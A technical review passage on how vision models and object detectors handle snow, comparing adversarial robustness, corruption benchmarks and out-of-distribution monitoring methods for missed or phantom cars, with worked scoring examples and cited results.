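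Snow can hide objects from people as well as models. A person still sees a car in an image that an attacker has slightly altered, but may not recognise one buried in snow up to its roof. In a laboratory test reported in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people sorted heavily distorted pictures into 16 categories. The distortions included mosaics, stickers and overlapping shapes, and the best models matched or beat the best people. None of the distortions was snow, but the test shows that human performance is not always a reliable standard when much of an object is hidden.

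Some adversarial attacks look like weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large comparison of vision models, cites two studies in which researchers optimised snow and other weather-like patterns to mislead programs that estimate motion. Natural snowfall would match these patterns only by chance.

### Confident errors and misleading cues

Artificial weather and other damage to an image can make a classifier overconfident, as attacks do. Kireev and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's calibration error rose from 2.9% on clean pictures to an average of 16.6% across fifteen kinds of damage. Real snow does not always have this effect, since the YOLO models that Mahin and colleagues tested stayed well calibrated on snowy streets.

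A detector can also fail without giving a low score to warn of it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, point out that a badly degraded image may produce few boxes or none. If there are none, the output looks the same as it would for an empty road.

Many of these errors probably arise because the model relies on features that predict the label well in training but are not essential to the object. An attacker can change the model's answer by altering such features slightly, while snow can hide them or, when heaped at the kerb, imitate them. In an example from *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), a misleading cue matches the label in 95% of the training data, and accuracy drops when the two no longer match in the test data. The paper also reports that training against attacks can make this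 problem worse or better, depending on the circumstances.

### Natural adversarial examples

Some unaltered photographs fool models as reliably as an attack does. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a dataset of 7,500 such photographs. They belong to 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Adversarial" here refers to how the researchers chose the pictures, since they did not change any pixels.

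The researchers downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users supply the labels, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, to 15 pictures, and picked clear examples by hand. For dragonflies, the network test cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925, the limit on confusions cut those to 1,452, and the selection by hand left 80.

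A newly trained ResNet-50 recognised only 2.17% of the final pictures, although such networks usually recognise at least 90% of ordinary pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% right. Other designs also did badly, which suggests the networks share weaknesses. A larger vision transformer reached 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers often used the background, for example by associating snow with shovels.

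The 2.17% is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only pictures that had fooled similar networks. Even among the dragonflies, only 11% of the downloaded pictures passed this filter. A collection of winter photographs chosen the same way could show which snow-covered cars a detector misses, but not what share it misses.

### Artificial snow and frost

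Researchers often test how models handle weather by using a program to add it to existing photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five strengths. Its "snow" corruption adds falling snow, and its "frost" corruption adds ice crystals like those on a lens or window. Neither puts snow on a car's roof, rounds off the car's outline or buries its wheels, so a model's score on artificial snow is weak evidence of how it handles accumulated snow.

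Artificial snow is still hard for fairly modern classifiers. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, recognised 66.9% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with the lightest snow and 41.9% with the heaviest. For frost, the figures were 73.2% and 54.1%.

Michaelis and colleagues extended the test to detectors by damaging images from three detection datasets. On COCO, the AP of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to an average of 18.2 across all kinds and strengths of damage. Becker and colleagues found that newer detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, also lose accuracy steadily as the damage gets stronger.

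To test whether gains on artificially damaged images carry over to real weather, Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted in the styles of random paintings. AP on artificially damaged Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, recovering about a fifth of the loss. On real snowy images from BDD100K, it rose from 23.6 to 24.2, recovering about a seventh of a much smaller loss. The gain on real snow was only 0.6 points, and those images may contain few snow-covered cars.

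Models may also score well on artificial snow because they saw similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues argue that image collections gathered from the web already contain most of the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. This familiarity is a problem for a test of how models handle unfamiliar images, but it helps a vehicle as long as the snow in the training images resembles the snow on the road.

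### Does training against attacks help in snow?

Adversarial training runs the attack search on each training image and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Kireev and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested adversarially trained models on ImageNet-C, which has larger pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly without and with adversarial training, averaged over the five strengths of each kind of damage.

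| Model and pictures | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, limit 0.1 | 82.8 → 86.6 | 80.6 → 86.9 | 88.5 → 77.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, limit 1 | 82.8 → 75.0 | 80.6 → 71.5 | 88.5 → 54.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.5 → 24.4 | 38.1 → 25.6 | 45.8 → 5.8 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 38.7 → 42.0 | 43.9 → 40.4 | 49.1 → 4.6 |

Adversarial training improves accuracy on snow and frost images in CIFAR-10 if the limit on the size of the perturbations is small. The gain for snow may be only 1.9 points rather than 3.8, because Kireev and colleagues list the score of the model without this training as 84.7 in another table. With a limit ten times larger, the adversarially trained model does worse than the one without the training. Kireev and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little benefit because they used ready-made models without adjusting the limit. Even with a well-chosen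 limit, the average gain across all types of image corruption was less than one point on 100 ImageNet classes.

The problem in the fog column may also occur on snowy streets. Fog reduces contrast, and a model trained to ignore small changes in pixel values may also ignore the faint edges that remain. A white car in front of a snowbank has similarly faint edges, but none of these experiments tested that case.

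Results for driving detectors are similarly discouraging. In *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023), a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K with a variant of adversarial training did about 5% better on damaged images overall but worse on those with artificial snow or fog. The paper suggests that snow and fog differ most from the small changes used in training and can hide small objects completely.

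SemSegBench & DetecBench compares 61 detectors and finds no correlation between resistance to adversarial attacks and resistance to other image damage. This evidence is weaker than the number of detectors suggests, because the comparison uses each detector's score on the kind of damage that harms it most. Nearly all the detectors fail on a few kinds, such as some motion blur, so the scores are all so low that a correlation would be hard to see. The scores also provide little information about snow in particular.

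A more promising approach is to train on images altered by realistic weather instead of small pixel changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how a second network can learn from data how a condition such as snow alters images, then generate training images with those alterations. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pictures of traffic signs. In the heaviest snow, an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one both fell below 70% accuracy. Classifiers trained with generated snow were about 76% accurate, and their calibration error was about 20%, compared with over 30% for the other two.

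Training on the most harmful generated snow had no clear benefit over training on random samples of it, with accuracies of 75.8% and 76.1% (p = 0.65). In rain, searching for the worst case did help, raising accuracy from 66.1% to 70.2%. The comparison with ordinary adversarial training is somewhat unfair because only the other classifiers were trained on anything like snow. The experiment also used a small network and 32 × 32 pixel images, and the task was classifying signs rather than detecting objects.

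Other results from 2026 also suggest that training protects a model mainly against the kinds of image damage it was trained on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that extra training on blur or noise helped with similar damage but neither helped nor hurt with other kinds. The paper calls this adversarial training, but it involved no search for an attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces a method that loses a smaller share of its accuracy than full adversarial training on three of five benchmarks, which cover both natural differences between datasets and artificial damage. The paper averages its results for artificial damage over fifteen kinds, so it is unclear how much the method helps with snow.

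A detector for adversarial attacks is also not designed to catch failures caused by weather. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one that is meant not to flag images with only natural damage. The paper reports 96.43% accuracy in a test with random noise but gives no figure for snow. If the detector works as intended, it should not flag a snow-covered car.

### Worst cases and error rates

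Defending against attacks calls for a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker can search for a rare weakness and use it repeatedly. The guarantee might be that no change to the image smaller than ε can alter the model's output. Snow on a car's roof changes the image by far more than ε, so the guarantee would not cover it.

For weather, the useful figures are how often each condition occurs and how often the detector errs in it. Suppose that a vehicle makes 90% of its drives in clear conditions, 8% in light snow and 2% among cars under thick snow, and that its detector misses 2%, 5% and 30% of parked cars respectively. If every drive passes the same number of parked cars, the overall miss rate is:

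- 0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 2.8%

This average doesn't show that on some mornings the detector misses almost a third of the parked cars. Those misses also happen at the same time, since the same snowfall covers every car in the street. Developers therefore need a separate error rate for each condition, including the rare ones, and enough examples to estimate it. With 100 independently chosen cars under thick snow, a measured miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points. The margin would be wider if the cars all came from the same few streets.

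## How does an out-of-distribution detector decide that an input is unfamiliar?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how well each input matches the training data and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Some methods calculate this score from the network's class scores. Others use its internal features or test how well a second network can reproduce the input. All of them measure familiarity rather than correctness, so they can flag a car that the object detector correctly found or fail to flag an object that it invented.

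### The highest class probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, which is the probability of the most likely class. The network calculates this probability from its raw class scores with the softmax function, as in the earlier example with a background class. For K classes with raw scores f₁ to f_K:

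- highest probability = e^(largest f) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

A familiar object usually has a much higher raw score for one class than for the others, so its highest probability is close to 1. An unfamiliar object's highest probability is often lower because no class scores much higher than the rest.

The highest probability can be misleading on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it averaged 91%. This can happen because the exponential function turns modest differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities. Unfamiliar inputs still tended to have lower values than familiar ones, so the highest probability can be useful for ranking inputs by familiarity.

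### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 1, −4 and −5, although the second set shows much weaker support for every class. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced a score that keeps this information:

- energy = −log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. Researchers usually reverse the sign so that a high value means "familiar". The result is the log-sum-exp of the raw scores.

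In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles gave its top class a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a house number, almost the same as the 1.0 it gave for a familiar picture. The negative energies were further apart, at 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the familiar picture. When the threshold for each score was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the energy score wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over six datasets, while the highest probability wrongly accepted 51%.

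Suppose an object detector has three classes (car, truck and pedestrian) and labels a clean car, a snow-covered car and a heap of snow all as cars. The table gives both scores for each box.

| What is in the box | Raw scores | Highest probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6.01 |
| Snow-covered car | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2.68 |
| Heap of snow (phantom) | 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 5.01 |

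For the snow-covered car, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 2.72, which add up to 14.59. The highest probability is 7.39/14.59, or 0.51, and the logarithm of 14.59 is 2.68.

A detector that flags inputs with a log-sum-exp below 4 flags the snow-covered car, which is a correct detection, and accepts the phantom, which is a false one. Flagging inputs whose highest probability is below 0.9 has the same effect. Raising the log-sum-exp limit to 5.5 would catch this phantom, but it would also flag every real car that scores between 4 and 5.5.

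### Setting a limit and measuring the result

Developers usually set the limit with held-out data, familiar examples that the network did not see in training. They choose a limit that accepts most of these examples, typically 95%, so they don't need any unfamiliar ones. For scores that measure distance from the training data, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes sorting the distances of the reference examples from smallest to largest. With 1,000 examples, the limit is the 950th distance, and the detector flags anything farther away.

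Such a limit flags about 5% of familiar inputs by design. In a camera image with 20 familiar objects, it averages one false alarm per image. This rate holds only while the inputs resemble the held-out data, so a limit set on summer images may flag a very different share of cars in winter.

One of the two measures that most studies report is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. It is the share of unfamiliar examples that the check wrongly accepts when its limit is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones (*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, 2025). A lower rate is better. Here, a "false positive" is any unfamiliar input that passes the check, whether or not it is a phantom detection.

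The other measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarises performance over all possible limits. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar example has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the test with handwritten digits and random noise, the AUROC was 90%, even though the classifier's highest probability averaged 91% on the noise.

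A detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. Suppose that 20 held-out boxes contain known objects, of which two have log-sum-exp scores of 3.6 and 4.2 and the rest score 6 or more. Five boxes with unknown objects score 2.7, 3.5, 4.4, 5.0 and 5.8. A limit of 4 accepts 19 of the 20 known objects and three of the five unknown ones, so the FPR95 is 60%. But the known object scores higher in 94 of the 100 possible pairs of a known and an unknown object, so the AUROC is 94%. FPR95 is the more practical measure because a vehicle has to use one particular limit.

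### Distance from the training data

Two inputs with similar class scores may have quite different internal features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used these features to flag both unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples. Their method calculates the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features normally vary around those averages. For an input x with features h(x), the score is:

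- M(x) = the largest value over all classes of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, so a high score again means "familiar". The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences that are rare in the training data. If the features vary independently, each one adds (difference / standard deviation)² to the squared distance.

Suppose one feature responds to paint colour and has a standard deviation of 2, because cars come in many colours, while another responds to wheels and has a standard deviation of 0.5. A difference of 2 in the colour feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the wheel feature adds 16.

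The 2018 paper tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. With the limit set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detector flagged 54.5% of the house numbers using the plain distance and 32.5% using the highest probability. Combining features from several layers and slightly altering each picture to raise its score increased the distance method's result to 96.4%.

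The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked this statistically and found that it did not hold for their network. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It scales the features of every example to length 1, which gives a list z, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

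- r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

The detector flags an input as unfamiliar if the distance to its k-th nearest training example exceeds a set limit. With k = 50, the value used for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a single odd training example cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

On five sets of unfamiliar pictures, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest neighbours, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for the highest probability. The Mahalanobis distance was particularly inconsistent, wrongly accepting 6% of the pictures in one set but 83.5% of those in Places365, a collection of photographs of places.

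### Reconstruction error

Another way to test familiarity is to train a network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The score is the difference between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂:

- reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖²

A network trained to reconstruct clear street scenes should reconstruct similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried an early version of this method, adding a component that reconstructs the input and using the quality of the reconstruction to judge whether the input was abnormal. On some tasks, but not all, this worked better than using the classifier's highest class probability.

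The reconstruction error also depends on how much detail an image contains. Even a network that has never been trained on snow can easily rebuild a smooth white surface, so a snow-covered car could have a lower error than a clean one with reflections in its windows.

A related score, ViM, uses features instead of pixels. It measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data, which is similar to measuring reconstruction error.

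### Recent comparisons on whole pictures

Distance-based methods performed best in several recent comparisons of detection methods for image classifiers. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tested scores based on probabilities, raw class scores, density and distance. Its own method had the best average results over six sets of unfamiliar pictures, and another distance method came second. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that its own distance method had the best overall result on ImageNet, with an FPR95 2.6 points lower than the next best.

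These rankings are less conclusive than they seem, because the top method in each paper is the one that paper introduces. The results also depend on the data. According to the covariance paper, the second-ranked method needs features that separate the known classes clearly, which is hard to guarantee. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and that its own method is not the best on every dataset.

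### One flag for the image or one for each box

Researchers first developed these scores for networks that classify a whole image. In an object detector, an image-level monitor calculates one score for the entire camera frame. It can warn about conditions that affect the whole view, such as thick snowfall or ice on the windscreen, even if the detector returns no bounding boxes.

But an image-level flag doesn't show which objects are affected. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *VOS* that part of an image can be unfamiliar while the rest is ordinary. If only one of ten cars on a street is covered in snow, features averaged over the whole frame may barely change.

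A box-level monitor scores each box separately, using its class scores or features, so the system can accept nine clean cars and mark a tenth as unknown. The monitor checks only the boxes that the detector returns, so it cannot flag a car that has no box or whose box fell below the confidence threshold. If the software deletes flagged boxes, it removes any phantom objects among them but also misses any real cars that were flagged.

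### Training with synthetic outliers

Ordinary training does little to lower the scores of unfamiliar objects, so adding real examples of them to the training data can help a great deal. Liu and colleagues also trained their classifier on a large, varied collection of web pictures, which reduced its average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. But Du and colleagues note that such a collection is expensive to assemble, and someone has to remove every picture that contains a known class.

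Their method, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), generates artificial outliers instead. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as one of the first methods to detect unfamiliar objects instead of unfamiliar images. VOS generates features and not pictures, because a list of features is much shorter than a list of pixels and so easier to model. During training, it repeats these steps:

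1. Calculate the average features of each known class and their shared covariance, as for the Mahalanobis distance.
2. Draw random points from a Gaussian distribution around each class average, and keep only the least likely ones. These virtual outliers lie around the edge of the class.
3. Calculate the energy of the virtual outliers and of the real training objects.
4. Train a small extra network to tell the two groups apart by their energy.

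The energy formula for a box includes a learned weight w for each class, because some classes are much more common than others:

- energy of a box = −log(w₁e^(f₁) + … + w_K e^(f_K))

Training minimises the usual errors in class and box position, plus a penalty for confusing real objects with outliers. In use, the extra network converts each box's energy into a probability that the box contains a known object. The monitor flags the box if this probability is below a limit, again typically set to accept 95% of known objects.

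Du and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K and tested it on COCO images chosen to contain none of the classes it had learned. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, the detector trained with VOS mistook 44.3% of unfamiliar objects for known ones. This error rate, called FPR95, was 60.1% for the energy score without VOS training and 80.9% for the highest class probability. VOS training barely changed the average precision on known objects, which was 31.3 with it and 31.2 without it.

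VOS relies on the Gaussian assumption, which Sun and colleagues found did not hold for their classifier. The outliers it generates also lie at the edges of the known classes, so training on them does little to make the network reject a heap of snow if its features are close to those of an average car.

### Recent results for boxes

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares the main scores on two ready-made Faster R-CNN detectors, one trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and the other on BDD100K. The unfamiliar objects came from COCO. VOS used its own retrained detectors, while the other methods in the table used the ready-made ones.

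| Score | VOC: AUROC | VOC: FPR95 | BDD100K: AUROC | BDD100K: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 83.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| Energy | 83.6 | 57.4 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 57.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 | 60.3 | 90.1 | 42.5 |
| ViM | 74.6 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 45.8 |
| VOS | 89.6 | 46.4 | 86.5 | 45.9 |
| PLUM | 91.5 | 44.2 | 95.1 | 24.4 |

Among the older scores that need no special training, nearest neighbours is the most consistent. The Mahalanobis distance is little better than guessing on VOC. PLUM, the study's new method, is also based on the Mahalanobis distance but has the highest AUROC on both datasets. It differs from the older Mahalanobis score mainly in which features it uses and which boxes it compares.

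PLUM takes its features from the end of the backbone, the general part of the network, because the later layers specialise in distinguishing the known classes and may discard information about anything else. PLUM also compares each box only with familiar boxes of similar size, and treats boxes that touch the edge of the image separately. On VOC, averaged over two sets of unfamiliar objects, using backbone features alone raised the AUROC of PLUM's distance from 58.5 to 74.2, comparing similar boxes alone raised it to 65.0, and doing both raised it to 93.0.

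Comparing each box with similar boxes also spreads false alarms more evenly. With one limit for all boxes on BDD100K, the share of familiar boxes flagged ranged from 0% to 36.6%, depending on their size and whether they touched the edge of the image. With PLUM, it ranged from 2.6% to 5.8%. A developer who checks only the overall 5% rate could miss that a monitor flags over a third of the familiar boxes in one group.

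Detectors may succeed in these tests partly by recognising the source of a picture, because the familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different collections. Lee, Park and Kang checked this by scoring boxes that contained only background, where the AUROC should be about 50 if the source has no effect. It was within 6 points of that in three of four pairings of datasets, but it was 73.5 with VOC and OpenImages, another photograph collection. They also cite an analysis in which VOS lost most of its advantage when the known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

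### Errors in the benchmark

Du and colleagues checked their test set of unfamiliar pictures by hand to remove known classes, but they missed some. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, ran a detector with more than 500 classes on the 1,852 pictures from OpenImages and found known objects, such as cars, in 104 of them. These objects made up about 13% of the tested detectors' detections in the set.

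When a detector correctly reports a car in one of these pictures and the monitor accepts it, the benchmark counts this as an error. He et al. estimate that such errors raised the FPR95 by 9.9 points for detectors trained on VOC and by 5.6 points for those trained on BDD100K.

The familiar pictures have the opposite problem, since some contain unknown objects, such as camels and penguins. He and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of the VOC test pictures and 16.5% of the BDD100K pictures contain such objects. If the detector puts a box on a camel, the benchmark labels the box familiar. The limit then has to be looser to accept 95% of the boxes labelled familiar, so more unfamiliar objects pass.

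Unusual examples of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, also loosen the limit. Leaving them out reduced the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour monitor on VOC from 53.8% to 44.7%. But a vehicle on the road cannot leave out unusual objects, and a snow-covered car may well be one.

### Teaching detectors to report fewer phantoms

A monitor can remove a phantom only after the detector has reported it, so He and colleagues also trained the detectors to report fewer phantoms. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to suggest categories that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and checked the suggestions by hand. They then collected about 2,000 pictures from these categories and used another detector to remove any that contained known objects.

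The next step was to fine-tune a detector called YOLOv10, which means continuing its training for a short time, here 20 passes through the data. The training combined the original driving images with the new pictures and treated everything in the new pictures as background:

- classification loss = loss on driving images + λ × loss on similar-looking outliers

The number λ sets how much the new pictures count in training. Training on them changes only the detector's weights, so the detector runs as fast as before. A nearest-neighbour monitor added as a second step takes about 0.3 milliseconds and 4 MB of memory.

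He and colleagues built two new test sets of about 1,000 pictures each, chosen to contain no known objects, so any box a detector reports in them is a phantom. The "near" set shows things that resemble the known classes, while the "far" set shows less similar things or plain backgrounds. The table gives the number of phantoms from three detectors trained on BDD100K.

| Detector and test set | Original | With monitor | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with monitor |
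|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN, near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN, far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR, near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR, far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |

For YOLOv10, fine-tuning and the monitor together removed 91% of the phantoms (88% in an earlier version of the study). Fine-tuning alone removed 84% and lowered average precision on known objects by about one point. The detector's average box confidence on the near set fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Raising the confidence threshold would also remove phantoms, but fine-tuning lowers their scores while largely preserving accuracy on real objects.

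The monitor contributed less, since after fine-tuning it still accepted 80 of the 133 near phantoms and 47 of the 85 far ones. These counts match the limit that He and colleagues set after leaving out unusual real objects. With those objects included, the team's error rates imply that the monitor would accept about 93 near phantoms and 57 far ones.

The method can also target a known weakness. Detectors trained on BDD100K often reported horses as pedestrians. Fine-tuning with 64 pictures of horses removed more than 60% of the false detections in other horse pictures, and 200 pictures removed more than 80%. Pictures of snowbanks might help too, but He and colleagues tried this only with horses, monkeys and cattle.

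Some false detections remained even after both steps. In one test, detectors trained on VOC still labeled a monkey on green grass as a bird, probably because birds in the training pictures often appear against greenery. Shape caused other errors, such as labeling a sculpture of a clothed bear as a person.

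## Do these warnings catch the errors that winter causes?

Out-of-distribution monitors catch only some of the errors that winter causes. The best image-level monitors flag nearly every snowy scene, but a detector may still work well in such a scene. Monitors that try to predict individual misses have had only modest success in bad weather. No published test appears to measure how often a monitor flags the snow-covered cars that a detector missed.

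### Should a monitor flag a snow-covered car?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag a car covered in snow. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD methods, counts such inputs as in-distribution because their class is known. Its example is a blurry picture of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced a test in which a monitor has to flag new classes but accept known classes that look different. Earlier studies had either left out such changes in appearance, known as covariate shift, or treated them as a reason to flag an input, which conflicts with the aim of building models that cope with new conditions. Their score combines a measure based on both content and style with one based on style alone, so that the effect of style cancels out. This might help with a white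 background, but it is less likely to help when snow hides a car's windows and lights, because that removes content too.

Ordinary monitors are far from this goal. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that modern methods can't flag most new classes without also flagging many altered pictures of known ones. The methods were better at flagging the altered pictures than the new classes, even when both were about equally far from the training data. A monitor meant to flag snowmobiles as a new class may therefore mainly flag known objects in snow.

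Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue instead that a monitor should flag whatever the model gets wrong, whether or not the input is familiar, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. The table compares what an ideal monitor would do under each view with the common practice of flagging anything unfamiliar.

| Situation | Flag new classes only | Flag anything unfamiliar | Flag errors |
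|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered car, detected | no | yes | no |
| Snow-covered car, missed | no | yes | yes |
| Clean car, missed | no | no | yes |
| Snowmobile, reported as a car | yes | yes | yes |

The two views conflict when a detector misses a snow-covered car. A full-spectrum monitor should accept the car as in-distribution, even though missing it is the kind of error that matters for a vehicle's safety.

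Guérin and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by simulating a monitor that separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures perfectly. They ran 54 tests, using two classifiers on each of 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. Even when the unfamiliar pictures all belonged to new classes, the perfect monitor typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share when the pictures were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and it rejected many correct answers.

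In one of their examples, a classifier recognised 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. A monitor that flagged every brightened picture would reject about four correct answers for each error it caught. The classifier only had to name the object in a tiny picture, so the figures do not apply to driving, but the same problem arises with any condition that a model usually handles well.

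It is better to judge a vehicle's warnings by whether they catch the detector's errors than by whether they flag unfamiliar conditions. But developers need labelled winter images to measure those errors, and have to repeat the test for every new detector. A flag for unfamiliar conditions is easier to build and can still be useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system used at night, when the classes are familiar but performance is likely to drop. Guérin and colleagues also mention a definition that would suit winter, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. By that definition, a street of cars thickly covered in snow could count as out-of-distribution, while a street of lightly dusted cars could count as familiar.

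### Do OOD methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that these scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Scores based on class probabilities measure a model's uncertainty about which known label to choose, while scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Training a model only to separate known classes also does not require it to learn the features that would reveal a different source.

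In one test, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from trucks, and the Mahalanobis distance distinguished them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 53.7, barely better than guessing. A car detector's monitor could miss a heap of snow in the same way if the snow shares the features that the detector uses to separate cars from pedestrians.

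Training on outliers, a common remedy, has limits too. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, which improved its detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10%. Training a detector to reject snowbanks could similarly lower its scores for snow-covered cars. Similar training by He and colleagues lowered YOLOv10's average precision on known objects by only about one point, but they did not test it on snow.

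The objection is strongest against monitors that rely on the detector's own features or class scores to recognise new classes. It is weaker against monitors that use a separate network trained on far more varied pictures, or that learn from examples of the detector's errors. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, although even the features of the largest model they tested could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures.

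They also recommend deciding whether the aim is to detect a change or to cope with it, and argue that coping is often better for mild covariate shift. That advice fits a car with a little snow on its roof, since correctly detecting the car is more useful than issuing a warning.

### A missed car leaves nothing to score

A box-level monitor scores only the boxes the detector reports, so it can flag an invented object but not a missed one. Ding and colleagues found that some objects missed in snow still have a candidate box below the confidence threshold, and a monitor could score these discarded boxes as well. It would then have to pick out the few that contain a car from thousands that contain nothing, which is the task the detector has just failed at. Other missed objects have no candidate box for a monitor to score.

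Low confidence elsewhere in the scene is not a reliable sign of a miss either. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tried to predict misses from the detector's highest confidence score in each of 6,019 lidar scans, treating a low score as a warning. The AUROC was 43.6, worse than guessing, probably because scans with a miss tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include an easy one with a high score.

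A warning about a missed car therefore has to come from the whole image, the individual pixels, another sensor or other frames.

### Recognising a snowy scene

The best results on real snow come from monitors that score the whole image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took features from large networks trained on broad collections of pictures. They modelled how common each combination of features is in clear street scenes and flagged images with rare combinations. The monitor does not need access to the vehicle's detector.

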